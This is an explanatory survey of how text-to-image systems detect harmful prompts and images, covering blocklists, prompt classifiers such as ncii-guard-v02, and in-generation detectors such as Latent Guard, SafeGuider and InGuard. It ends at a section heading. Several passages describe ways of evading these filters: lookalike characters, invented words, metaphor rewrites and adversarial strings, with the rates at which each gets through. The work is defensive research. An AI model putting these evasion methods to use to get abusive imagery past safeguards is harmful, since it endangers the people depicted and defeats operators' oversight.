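# Detecting harmful prompts and images in text-to-image systems

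## How a picture is made from a prompt, and where it can be checked

A text-to-image system consists of a generative model, which makes a picture from a written request called a prompt, and the software and checks around it. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Providers forbid some of what people ask for, such as sexual pictures of children, and enforce the ban largely with detectors, which are programs that sort prompts or pictures into allowed and disallowed. The information a detector can use depends on where it runs between the request and the finished picture.

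### From words to pixels

Many systems would use a latent diffusion model to draw a harmless prompt such as "a red bicycle leaning against a stone wall". Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021).

A text encoder, which is a language network, first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Early Stable Diffusion models used a CLIP-type encoder, as *What the DAAM* (2022) explains. Z-Image, a recent model from Alibaba, uses Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose language model with about 4 billion parameters.

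The picture starts as random noise on a small grid. Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder restores the image from it. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128, with one sixty-fourth as many positions. Most of the bits in a digital image record detail that people barely perceive. The compression drops much of that detail, so the steps that need the most computation can run on the small grid.

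That expensive part is denoising. In training, the denoising network receives the latent of a captioned image with some noise mixed in, and has to predict the noise. The quantity it learns to minimise is the squared error

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the noise that the researchers added, z_t the noisy latent at time t, τ(y) the embeddings of the caption y, and ε_θ the network's prediction. To make a new picture the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Layers of a type known as cross-attention let each position in the latent draw on the tokens that matter most for it, which is how "red" ends up on the bicycle and usually not on the wall.

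Newer models often use a variant called flow matching, whose arithmetic matters for detection. *InGuard* (2026), a paper from an Alibaba team on safety checks for image generators, describes it as follows. Let x₀ be the starting noise and x₁ the finished latent. In training, the states in between lie on a straight line, x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀, and the network learns the velocity along that line, v = x₁ − x₀. The model then generates an image by repeatedly taking small steps in the predicted direction. The base version of Z-Image takes 50 steps and the faster Turbo version takes 8, according to *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026). After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

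Other systems use a multimodal language model, in which one architecture both interprets the request and produces the picture. OpenAI moved to this approach in March 2025, when its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described image generation as native to GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image also belongs to a natively multimodal family, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026).

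In practice, multimodal models understand prompts better than diffusion models do. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared five multimodal models with two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, using 1,184 prompts chosen to elicit unsafe pictures. The multimodal models produced more unsafe pictures, partly because the diffusion models often failed to understand the request. On 50 awkwardly worded prompts from an online forum, the two diffusion models returned garbled images 80% and 66% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the multimodal models. An automatic classifier labelled nearly all the garbled images as safe. On one set of prompts translated into Chinese, both diffusion models scored zero for unsafe output because they could not understand the language.

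This result does not hold for all diffusion models. Z-Image is also a diffusion model, but it uses a modern language model as its text encoder, and *InGuard* found that the Turbo version of Z-Image produced disallowed pictures for 64% of pornographic test prompts in both English and Chinese. The two papers use different prompts and labelling, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, whatever protection came from generators misinterpreting prompts seems to be disappearing.

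### Where a check can sit

The earliest check is a prompt filter, which reads the request before the system has drawn anything, so refusing at this stage takes little computation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a filter that uses a language model to compare each request with the company's policy. Where users can upload a photograph for editing, OpenAI also checks the photograph, both alone and together with the instruction. The combined check is needed because a holiday photo and a short editing instruction can each look harmless but together produce an abusive edit.

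However, a prompt only loosely determines the picture, because the starting noise is random and generators differ in what they can draw. *InGuard* generated one picture per prompt on each of five models and used a vision-language model to label the results. Prompts it had classed as risky produced disallowed pictures 21.6% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the type of content. For benign prompts, the rate was at most 3.2% in any group. A filter that classified every prompt correctly would therefore still block many requests that would have produced harmless pictures, and allow a few that would produce disallowed ones.

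An in-generation detector works later in the process, on the generator's internal representations. A small classifier can grade the request from the embeddings that the text encoder already computes, without a second language model. *InGuard* sorts prompts this way into three grades. It blocks the worst, adjusts the embeddings of the doubtful ones and leaves the rest unchanged.

A detector can also read the half-finished latent. Halfway through, the latent is still mostly noise, but the straight-line arithmetic above can estimate where the process will end. From any intermediate state, the estimate is x_t + (1 − t)·v, which takes one multiplication and one addition per number. In an example from Z-Image-Turbo, the decoded estimate shows a recognisable scene by the second or third step, while the latent itself still looks like static. If the detector recognises disallowed content at that point,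 it can stop the process before the remaining steps run.

An image classifier checks the finished picture. Stable Diffusion comes with one, a CLIP-based filter that flags sexual content, and OpenAI runs a larger multimodal model on each output before the user sees it. This check can run only after the system has done all the computation to generate the picture, but it is the only one that examines what the user would receive.

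The last place to check is the account. The fifteenth rewording of a refused request may look harmless on its own, but not when seen with the previous fourteen. Runway promises in *Our Approach to Child Safety* to permanently ban anyone who sexualises children with its video and image tools and, where appropriate, to report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. OpenAI sometimes suspends accounts when its reviewers find a continuing pattern of biological misuse.

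### What providers forbid

There is no standard list of harm categories. OpenAI reports test results for sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse and wrongdoing, and a residual category that includes religious figures and compromising depictions of real people. Leng and colleagues use five categories: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. *InGuard* uses three: pornography, gore and copyrighted characters. T2I-RiskyPrompt, a public benchmark, has its own taxonomy. Two kinds of sexual content need separate names because the law and the harm are different. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual pictures of a real, identifiable person made or shared without their consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal to make or possess in most countries.

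Some of these categories can be judged almost entirely from the image, because open wounds and nudity are visible. People still disagree about degree, such as how much blood makes a battle scene gory, but someone with the written policy and the image could usually decide without knowing who made it or why.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) can't be identified from the picture alone. A classifier can detect that a picture shows a naked woman, but not whether she is a real person or whether she consented. A service that bans all nudity can block the picture without knowing either, but one that permits adult content has to look for other evidence, such as a name in the prompt or an uploaded photograph of a face.

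CSAM is often hard to identify because age is hard to judge. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* sets the age threshold at 18, but no visible feature separates a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. A drawn or generated figure has no birth date, so the decision depends on its apparent age and the prompt.

Whether a picture is a political fake depends on who it shows and what happened. A realistic picture of a politician in handcuffs could be a forgery or an illustration for a satirical column, and if the arrest took place, it might closely match a genuine press photograph. OpenAI warns in its card that greater realism allows more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events. Hate imagery is also ambiguous, though less so, since a swastika may appear in a history lesson as well as in propaganda.

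Copyrighted characters are a harder case than they seem. The policy in *InGuard* forbids five characters, including Doraemon, the blue robot cat from Japanese comics, but permits Doraemon's companion Nobita and lookalikes. One test prompt for a lookalike asks for "a round blue robot animal without ears". A generator may well draw Doraemon from that description, in which case an allowed prompt would produce a forbidden picture. A rights holder who wanted a picture of its own character would have a legitimate purpose, but its prompt would be forbidden.

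### Detection, removal and control of the model

A detector doesn't change what the generator can produce, but a separate line of research tries to remove the generator's ability to produce harmful content. The removal methods that *InGuard* reviews, such as Concept Ablation and Erased Stable Diffusion, retrain the model so that its weights, the parameters it has learned, no longer support a given concept. Retraining costs money each time, and it can make the model worse at depicting harmless related concepts. An approach between detection and removal is to adjust the embeddings of a risky prompt, which changes the input to the denoiser but not the weights. Detectors also contribute to removal, since OpenAI uses safety classifiers to keep explicit material out of its training data.

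Published results do not always show why a prompt led to a safe picture. When OpenAI tested the larger of its two Images 2.5 models on prompts written to break its rules, 89% of the sexual prompts were blocked and 10% ended in a safe picture. Of the political prompts, 9% were blocked and 90% ended in a safe picture. A safe picture might mean that the model steered away from the request, or that the prompt would not have produced a rule-breaking picture on any model. OpenAI's table does not separate these cases.

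Whether any of the checks run depends on who operates the model. In hosted moderation, a provider that controls the model runs the checks on its own servers, and the user receives either a picture or a refusal. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on their own hardware. *Z-Image* (2025) introduces one such model and reports that its Turbo version fits on a consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The safety checker is a separate program, so someone running the model privately can leave it out. Leng and colleagues turned off every external safeguard on seven public models to measure the models alone.

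Which checks are in place depends partly on who runs the model. A company that builds a public website on Z-Image can add every check described above, and *InGuard* is meant for such operators. Someone who runs the same weights on their own laptop decides which checks to use, if any.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Most detectors produce a score, say from 0 to 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system blocks the prompt or image. In a hypothetical test, a team runs a prompt filter on 1,000 prompts, of which 200 are harmful, with the threshold at 0.5.

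| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 60 | 740 | 800 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 180 of 240, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, here 60 of 800, or 7.5%. People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate. Both depend on the same 60 mistakes, but precision is measured against the 240 flagged items and the false-positive rate against the 800 harmless ones.

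The team then raises the threshold to 0.8, and the filter flags 150 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones. Precision rises to about 94% and the false-positive rate falls to 1.25%, but recall drops to 75%. The filter itself has not changed, so recall is a poor measure of its quality without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. In this example the base rate is one in five, far higher than an ordinary service would expect.

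In OpenAI's test, 21.9% of the prompts for the larger model, across all categories, ended in a block, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. Dividing the first figure by the sum of the two gives a recall of about 95%, if every block stopped a picture that would have broken the rules. Some probably did not, since OpenAI refuses certain requests before any picture exists. The test gives no false-positive rate because it used prompts designed to produce violations, so it doesn't show how often the system would block a harmless request such as the bicycle.

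## Keyword lists and classifiers that read the prompt

The simplest prompt filter is a blocklist, a list of forbidden words and phrases. The software refuses any prompt that contains one. Checking a prompt takes almost no computation, and the operator can trace every refusal to a particular word or phrase.

Blocklists reject harmless prompts that happen to use a listed word. A ban on "nude", for example, also stops a decorator who wants to see a room in a nude shade. They also miss harmful prompts that contain no listed word, because people can describe the same picture in many ways. A longer list catches more harmful prompts but also rejects more harmless ones.

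Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, built a blocklist from their own benchmark of 6,432 risky prompts in 14 categories. They used GPT-4o to extract keywords from each prompt and kept roughly the 20 most frequent for most categories. For politicians, company logos and cartoon characters, they listed every name that appeared. The list had about 1,080 entries and caught 92.9% of the prompts. For drug crimes, a single keyword caught about 90%. The list did worst, at 69%, on a mixed category of other illegal acts, which share little vocabulary.

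The 92.9% is probably too high, because the researchers tested the list on the prompts it came from. Every prompt in the benchmark is risky, so the test also can't show how many harmless prompts the list would block. The entries include "dark", "store", "cash" and "Alice", so a plain word match would block requests for a picture of a grocery store or a birthday card for a girl called Alice. According to *InGuard*, most public benchmarks have the same gap because they release only risky prompts.

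Users of commercial systems have complained about refusals that look like blocklist errors. A maker of tabletop games wrote on Adobe's forum that an image tool banned "male soldier" but allowed "female soldier" (*Too many terms are blocked, including completely fair ones*, 2023). Mr_Who_Are_You reported on Google's developer forum that "boy" and "adolescent" led to refusals of harmless prompts (*False Prompt Blocks*). These are individual, unconfirmed reports, and a trained classifier could produce the same refusals.

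### How a text classifier scores a prompt

A supervised text classifier learns from labelled examples. Like the generator's text encoder, it splits the prompt into tokens, but its language network reduces them to one list of numbers for the whole prompt. Because the network processes the words together, "strip" has a different effect next to "varnish" than next to an item of clothing. A final layer computes two numbers from that list, z₀ for "safe" and z₁ for "harmful", and a formula called softmax converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

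s = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

The filter flags the prompt if its score s reaches the threshold. A standalone classifier does all this with its own network instead of the generator's text encoder.

hfmlsoc's *ncii-guard-v02* is a standalone classifier with a narrow task. It reads instructions for editing a photograph and flags those that ask to undress or sexualise the person in it. hfmlsoc is an account on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The documentation for the first version, hfmlsoc's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1*, defines the harmful label by what the edit would do to a real person's photo. A change of clothes that leaves the amount of nudity about the same counts as safe.

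Both versions start from the smallest of Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1* models, which has 270 million parameters and represents a text as 640 numbers. hfmlsoc calls it an encoder and uses it as one, but its architecture is decoder-only, the type more familiar from chatbots. Each token's representation draws on no later tokens, so the model uses the last token's representation for the whole text. Microsoft trained the small models for low-end devices, which suited hfmlsoc's aim of making a filter that anyone running a public demo could add at little cost.

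hfmlsoc left the 270 million parameters fixed and trained a small adapter with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For each weight matrix W that it adapts, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and replaces W with W + (α/r)·BA. The rank r is 8 here and α is 16. For a matrix of 640 by 640, training would then adjust 10,240 numbers instead of 409,600. Afterwards hfmlsoc added the corrections to the original weights, so the classifier loads like any other model.

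### Cleaning the text and choosing the examples

People trying to get past a filter sometimes alter a word's spelling so that it looks ordinary to a human but is an unfamiliar string to the software. *ncii-guard-v02* therefore runs a normaliser before the network. The normaliser deletes invisible characters and characters that control text direction. It also maps 30 Cyrillic and Greek characters to the Latin letters they resemble, and reduces accented letters and stylistic variants to plain ones.

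This cleaning garbles Russian, Greek and other non-Latin text, and hfmlsoc warns operators to use the filter only on English. That excludes a good deal of real traffic. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) put image-editing demos on Hugging Face that logged each request and returned only an error message. In a week, the demos collected 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages.

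The training set has 103,163 prompts, of which 9,218 (8.9%) are harmful. It combines curated editing instructions with altered copies of them, since the normaliser can't reverse every kind of alteration. hfmlsoc also added harmful commands made from templates. The harmful examples in the first version were largely synthetic, because real ones are hard to collect.

The set also includes hard negatives, harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, such as "change the walls to a nude shade" and "strip the varnish from this table". Without them, a classifier could do well in training by learning that "nude" and "strip" mean harm, and would then make the same errors as a blocklist. *ncii-guard-v02* gives the varnish prompt a score of 0.000.

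### Why the second version dropped class weighting

During training, the classifier tries to minimise a loss called cross-entropy. For one prompt, with y = 1 if it is harmful and y = 0 if not, the weighted form is

−w·y·ln(s) − (1 − y)·ln(1 − s)

where w is the weight on harmful examples. Earlier versions of the filter used a weight of about 10, because the data had about ten harmless prompts for each harmful one. Developers do this so that the rare class has as much influence on training as the common one. *ncii-guard-v02* uses no weighting, so w is 1.

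The weight changes what a score means. Take a group of prompts that the classifier can't tell apart, and let q be the share of them that is harmful. The score that minimises the loss for this group is

s = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With w = 1, the best score is q. With w = 10, the best score for a group in which one prompt in five is harmful is 0.71, so a threshold of 0.5 flags the whole group even though 80% of it is harmless. The same threshold flags any group in which more than one prompt in eleven is harmful. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026) describes this effect as adding ln w to the log-odds, an increase of 2.3 when w = 10.

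In theory, an operator could cancel the shift by raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.91. But the formula describes an ideal learner, and *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* cites earlier work in which this simple reversal failed on a trained classifier. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) corrected the scores of a weighted chest X-ray classifier, but only by using a model of how the classifier learns.

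*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that correcting for class imbalance made logistic regression models greatly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome. The corrections did not make the models better at ranking patients by risk.

hfmlsoc attributes most of the second version's gain in precision to dropping the weights. That is plausible, but some of the gain might also have come from raising the first version's threshold. The published scores can't settle it. The first version had an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of about 0.92, and the second has 0.86 to 0.89 depending on the threshold. The two test sets differ, so the lower figure doesn't mean the filter got worse.

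### Results at different thresholds

The test set for *ncii-guard-v02* has 980 prompts in ordinary spelling, 70 of them harmful.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Harmless prompts flagged (of 910) | Harmful prompts missed (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.851 | 0.900 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.20 | 0.861 | 0.886 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.30 | 0.870 | 0.857 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.870 | 0.857 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 0.909 | 0.857 | 6 | 10 |
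| 0.80 | 0.923 | 0.857 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.936 | 0.829 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.935 | 0.951 | 0.829 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 0.967 | 0.829 | 2 | 12 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags 69 prompts, 60 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.870, a recall of 0.857 and a false-positive rate of about 1%. Changing the threshold affects few prompts because most score close to 0 or 1. Raising it from 0.30 to 0.80 cuts false alarms from nine to five without increasing the number of harmful prompts missed. At the highest threshold in the table, the filter misses only two more harmful prompts than at 0.5.

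hfmlsoc doesn't recommend a high threshold, even though these figures seem to favor one, because a higher threshold loses more recall on altered text. It intends the filter as one signal for human reviewers and advises against automatic blocking.

With only 70 harmful prompts, each one changes recall by 1.4 percentage points. A confidence interval gives a range of values for the true recall that fit the test result. One common version, the 95% Wilson interval, is

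(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured recall, n the number of harmful prompts and z = 1.96. With p = 60/70 and n = 70, the centre is 0.839 and the margin is 0.082, so the interval runs from 75.7% to 92.1%. The filter might miss one harmful prompt in thirteen, or one in four. Ten times as many harmful prompts would cut the margin to about 2.6 points.

A single false alarm can also change the precision figures noticeably. At a threshold of 0.935, hfmlsoc reports a precision of 0.951 for the published model and 0.967 for a copy that stores its numbers less exactly, a difference of one false alarm.

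The interval accounts only for chance in which 70 prompts were included in the test. It doesn't account for distribution shift, a difference between the test data and the data the filter processes in use. People trying to evade the filter are one source of such a shift.

### What altered text does to recall

hfmlsoc rewrote the test prompts in 35 ways and scored each set separately. Some rewrites changed individual characters, and others paraphrased the request. Median recall across the 35 sets was 0.729 at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.857 on ordinary spelling. At 0.935 it was 0.653, compared with 0.829. Taking all the altered harmful prompts together, the filter missed 617 of 2,070 at the lower threshold and 749 at the higher one. (Thirty-five full sets of 70 would make 2,450, and hfmlsoc doesn't explain the difference.)

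Changes to characters lowered recall the most, to 0.514 in three sets. One of these sets used lookalike characters that hfmlsoc had picked from outside the normaliser's table. Several of the other weak sets used kinds of alteration that were in the training data, so training on altered copies helped less than hoped. False alarms also rose in some sets because hfmlsoc had altered the harmless prompts too, and in one set they doubled from 9 to 18.

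The filter had perfect recall on two sets of paraphrases, better than on the original wording. This may reflect the design of the test more than the filter's ability. For instance, if a paraphrase applies only to prompts with a common verb, the set might contain mostly easy cases.

Ordinary misspellings seem to matter much less, at least for one other filter. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested an open-source classifier called NSFW-T on prompts with random typos. Its recall fell by 0.7 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the number of typos, and its false-positive rate changed by less than half a point. Unlike an evader who keeps altering a prompt until it gets through, someone who types badly isn't aiming at the filter's weak points.

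### General-purpose filters

Most operators need to catch more than one kind of request. NSFW-T uses DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify any text as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a hosted service that scores text or images for several kinds of harm. LatentGuard compares the prompt's embedding with the embeddings of harmful concepts on a list, so it works like a blocklist that matches meaning instead of spelling.

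Kim and colleagues tested all three on 2,216 harmful prompts from T2I-RiskyPrompt and 2,400 harmless ones based on photo captions. They mainly studied how error rates differ across English dialects, but they also report results for standard American English. They sent OpenAI's service the prompts without images.

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 71.62% | 15.58% |
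| LatentGuard | 37.27% | 3.79% |
| OpenAI moderation, text only | 30.01% | 0.21% |

NSFW-T caught more than twice as many harmful prompts as OpenAI's service, but it also flagged nearly one in six harmless prompts. OpenAI's service flagged about five of the 2,400 harmless prompts. Each classifier ran at a single threshold, so the results don't show which is better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

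Recall is low partly because the harmful prompts include company logos, cartoon characters and politicians, which a general moderation service may not be designed to catch. Zhang and colleagues saw the same problem when they put NSFW-T in front of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share of explicit sexual prompts that led to a forbidden picture fell from 97.6% to 1.3%, but for logos it fell only from 73.7% to 62.7%. Across all categories, the share was 17.0% with NSFW-T and 11.9% with the keyword list, which had the advantage of being drawn from the same prompts.

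The two filters also had different weaknesses. Invented words that steer the generator towards a forbidden picture often got past the keyword list but were the least successful attack against NSFW-T. Prompts that a language model rewrote using metaphors worked better against it.

How an operator prepares the text can matter as much as the choice of network. For *DiffGuard*, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) trained three filters with 67 to 125 million parameters on about 250,000 texts. They had few real prompts for explicit pictures, so they used material such as Wikipedia comments and descriptions of film scenes. On one test set, their smallest filter flagged 29.7% of unmodified safe prompts. Converting the prompts to lower case and removing punctuation and numbers beforehand cut that rate to 10.1% and barely changed the share of unsafe prompts the filter missed. For the middle-sized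 filter, the same cleaning cut false alarms from 24.5% to 4.5% but nearly doubled the misses, from 3.2% to 6.1%.

### What the prompt leaves out

Even a classifier that never misread a prompt would lack some of the facts it needs. Neither the text nor the picture shows whether there was consent, so hfmlsoc describes the output of its first version only as a signal of risk. In one request that Bouchaud and Semenzin logged, only the uploaded picture showed that the subject was a minor, so a filter that reads only the text would give that request the same score as one about an adult.

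Even prompts that researchers collected as risky often don't produce risky pictures. Zhang and colleagues ran prompts from I2P, an earlier collection of 4,703 risky prompts from a public prompt website, through eight open models. Automatic image classifiers labelled only 32% of the resulting pictures as risky. Some of the prompts may have been harmless, since they were chosen with automatic tools, and the image classifiers also make mistakes. The figure was 74% for Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, from which they had removed every prompt whose pictures lacked the intended content.

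The mismatch makes some published comparisons hard to interpret. El Khader and colleagues report a recall of 95% for DiffGuard and compare it with 78% for a classifier that examines finished images, but the two figures measure performance on different tasks.

A standalone prompt filter also gives a prompt the same score regardless of which model will generate the picture, even though models differ in how often they produce forbidden pictures. Zhang and colleagues gave two models the same explicit sexual prompts and generated two pictures for each prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced at least one forbidden picture for 97.6% of the prompts, while PixArt, whose developers had probably suppressed such content, did so for 20.8%.

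## Detectors inside the generator

The generator has to encode a prompt before it can produce an image, so a detector that reuses its internal activations can be very small. The classifier that InGuard attaches to Z-Image's text encoder has 5.8 million parameters, while the encoder has about 4 billion.

A detector attached to the text encoder can refuse a request before denoising starts but, like a standalone filter, it gives a prompt the same score regardless of which denoising network generates the image. A detector attached to the denoising network runs later and uses more computation, but its score reflects the particular image being formed, including the effect of the random starting noise.

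### Matching a prompt to a list of concepts

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, introduced the meaning-based blocklist that Kim and colleagues later tested. The operator supplies a list of forbidden concepts, such as "murder". A small trained layer on top of the generator's CLIP text encoder turns each concept c into a vector h_c, and turns the prompt into a vector h_p,c. The prompt's vector depends on the concept because the layer uses cross-attention to emphasise related tokens. In "a man gets murdered", the last word should count for much more than the others. The system refuses the prompt if, for any concept on the list,

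1 − cos(h_c, h_p,c) < γ

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and γ is the threshold.

The layer learns by contrastive training. Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts about each concept and then rewrite them without it, so that "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". Training moves a concept's vector towards the prompt that contains it, and away from the rewritten prompt and the other prompts in the batch. Removing the rewritten prompts from training lowered the detector's AUC on prompts that used synonyms from 0.914 to 0.607. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

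The researchers trained on 578 concepts and held back another 145. They tested three kinds of harmful prompt: ones that name the concept, ones that use a synonym, and ones in which an attack program replaced the concept with a string that the text encoder treats as equivalent. Half the prompts in each test were harmless, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| | Concept named | Synonym | Adversarial string |
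|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, training concepts | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Latent Guard, new concepts | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| Word blocklist, training concepts | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| Word blocklist, new concepts | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |

The detector does almost as well on new concepts as on training concepts, but the new concepts were on the list it used in the test. The result shows that an operator can add a concept without retraining, but it doesn't show whether the detector catches harms nobody listed. When Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the list, accuracy on prompts from another research project fell from 79.4% to 54.8%. Latent Guard did much worse in Kim and colleagues' test, perhaps partly because the harmful prompts included logos and politicians.

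### Reading the end token and the attention heads

CLIP marks the end of every prompt with a special token, whose embedding draws on all the tokens before it. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer network to classify prompts from that embedding, a list of 768 numbers. They used 9,275 harmless captions and 10,585 harmful prompts. Some of the harmful prompts replaced explicit words with indirect ones, and others contained strings that look meaningless to a person but have embeddings similar to those of harmful content.

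On held-out prompts from the same sources, SafeGuider missed 2.05% of the sexual prompts with indirect wording and 1.12% of those with strings. On four collections of sexual prompts not used in training, it missed between 0.01% and 5.48%. It wrongly flagged 0.70% of harmless captions from the training source and 0.15% of captions from another source. Qi and colleagues also attacked their own detector with full knowledge of its design. The share of attacks that got past it and produced explicit pictures rose from 0.46% to at most 1.84%. Most of the prompts they altered enough to get past it no longer produced explicit pictures.

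Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Interpreting NSFW Prompts in Text-to-Image Models Through Uncovering Harmful Semantics*, looked further inside the text encoder. Their method, HiddenGuard (also known as AEIOU), uses the encoder's attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that gather information from other tokens. They found that harmful and harmless prompts overlap in the final embedding but separate clearly in the outputs of some heads. For each head, they compute a direction

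u = S⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

where the two μ are the head's average outputs for harmful and harmless training prompts, and S measures the spread within each group. A new prompt's score for that head is how far its output extends along u. The final score is the average over all heads, of which the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 144.

Wang and colleagues trained their detector on 5,000 prompts, chosen at random from a pool of more than 35,000, and tested it on the rest. Recall was 96.6%, the false-positive rate was 0.85%, and each check took 0.64 milliseconds. Because the split was random, these are in-distribution results. A version trained without adversarial prompts, which gives better evidence of how the method generalises, still recognised 95% to 100% of the prompts from three attack methods. An attacker with a copy of the text encoder and knowledge of the defence succeeded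 on 28% of target prompts, compared with 75% against a simple check for sensitive words. Adding 25 successful attacks to the training data, with extra weight, cut the attacker's success rate from 28% to 6%.

The false-positive rates are probably too low. HiddenGuard's harmless prompts are photo captions, and Wang and colleagues removed every caption that contained a sensitive word. A blocklist of those words would have raised no false alarms on the remaining captions. Qi and colleagues kept some captions with words such as "nude", but their harmless prompts are also captions.

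The harmful prompts are doubtful too. Both papers use I2P, a collection of prompts from websites that mostly produced harmless pictures when Zhang and colleagues tested it. One of Wang and colleagues' examples of a hateful prompt begins "ghost as an emoji, telegram sticker design". Prompts from such websites are also full of art jargon that photo captions lack, so a detector could do well partly by recognising the style.

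### How InGuard grades a prompt

InGuard, which the Alibaba team published in September 2026, checks both the prompt's embeddings and the forming picture. The first check starts by averaging the token embeddings:

ē = Σ mᵢeᵢ / Σ mᵢ

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and mᵢ is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding. Mean pooling turns a prompt of any length into a single vector. The average ignores word order, but each embedding already reflects its context because the text encoder processed the tokens together.

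A small network then converts the vector into a grade from 0 to 5 for sexual content, a grade from 0 to 5 for gore, and a code from 0 to 7 for copyrighted characters. On the sexual scale, ordinary swimwear is grade 2 and explicit content is grade 5. InGuard's classifier got 93.0% to 93.8% of the sexual-content grades right on the five open-weight generators tested, compared with 90.7% for mE5, a standalone classifier with 282 million parameters. It also raised fewer false alarms on harmless prompts, 3.8% to 6.6% compared with 8.0% for mE5.

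InGuard blocks a prompt with a sexual-content grade of 5 on every generator. For gore, the blocking grade is 2, 4 or 5, depending on the generator. InGuard sends a remaining prompt to a repair step if it has a sexual-content grade of at least 3, has a gore grade of at least 2, or asks for one of the five forbidden characters. It runs the second check, on the latent, for every request that reaches denoising.

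### Estimating the finished latent

The second check uses the first section's estimate of the finished latent. To derive it, start from the straight-line equation x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀, where x₀ is the starting noise and x₁ the finished latent. Since v = x₁ − x₀, the noise x₀ equals x₁ − v, and substituting this gives

x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·(x₁ − v)

x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₁ − (1 − t)·v

x_t = x₁ − (1 − t)·v

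and therefore

x₁ = x_t + (1 − t)·v

If a single number in the latent starts at −2 and should end at 3, its velocity is 5. At t = 0.4 its value is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0, which is still far from 3, but adding the velocity times the remaining time gives the correct final value, 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.

The velocity is known exactly during training, but in use the generator has only the network's prediction. Many finished latents are compatible with the same noisy state, so the network learns to predict roughly the average of their velocities. Early estimates of the finished picture are therefore blends of possible pictures, and they sharpen as the noise falls.

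InGuard checks the latent after four of nine steps on Z-Image-Turbo, five of ten on three other models and nine of twenty on InternVL-U. At those points, its detector's average F1 score was 0.26 to 1.71 percentage points below that of a classifier that examined the finished picture.

### Training the latent detector in two stages

The latent detector is a ConvNeXt-Base, an image-recognition network with 88.6 million parameters, pretrained to classify photographs. A latent has a different number of channels from a photograph and stores compressed features instead of colours, so the team replaced the network's first layer and retrained the rest in two stages.

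The first stage, distillation, needs no safety labels. The team took ordinary photographs and ran each one through the generator's encoder to get its latent. A frozen copy of the original network, the teacher, receives the photograph, and the new network, the student, receives the latent. The student learns to produce the same features as the teacher by minimising

1 − cos(f_student, f_teacher)

plus similar terms for four intermediate stages of the network. In the second stage, the student learns from labelled latents. These are one-step estimates that the team saved while generating pictures from its own prompts, and they include borderline cases such as suggestive but not explicit images.

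Splitting the training this way saves computation because encoding a photograph took 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, while generating a picture to label took 5 to 28 seconds. On Z-Image-Turbo with 5,000 labelled latents, distillation raised the average F1 score from 86.6% to 90.2%, about the same as training without distillation on 20,000. With 50,000 labelled latents, the gain shrank to less than a percentage point.

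### InGuard against an outer guardrail

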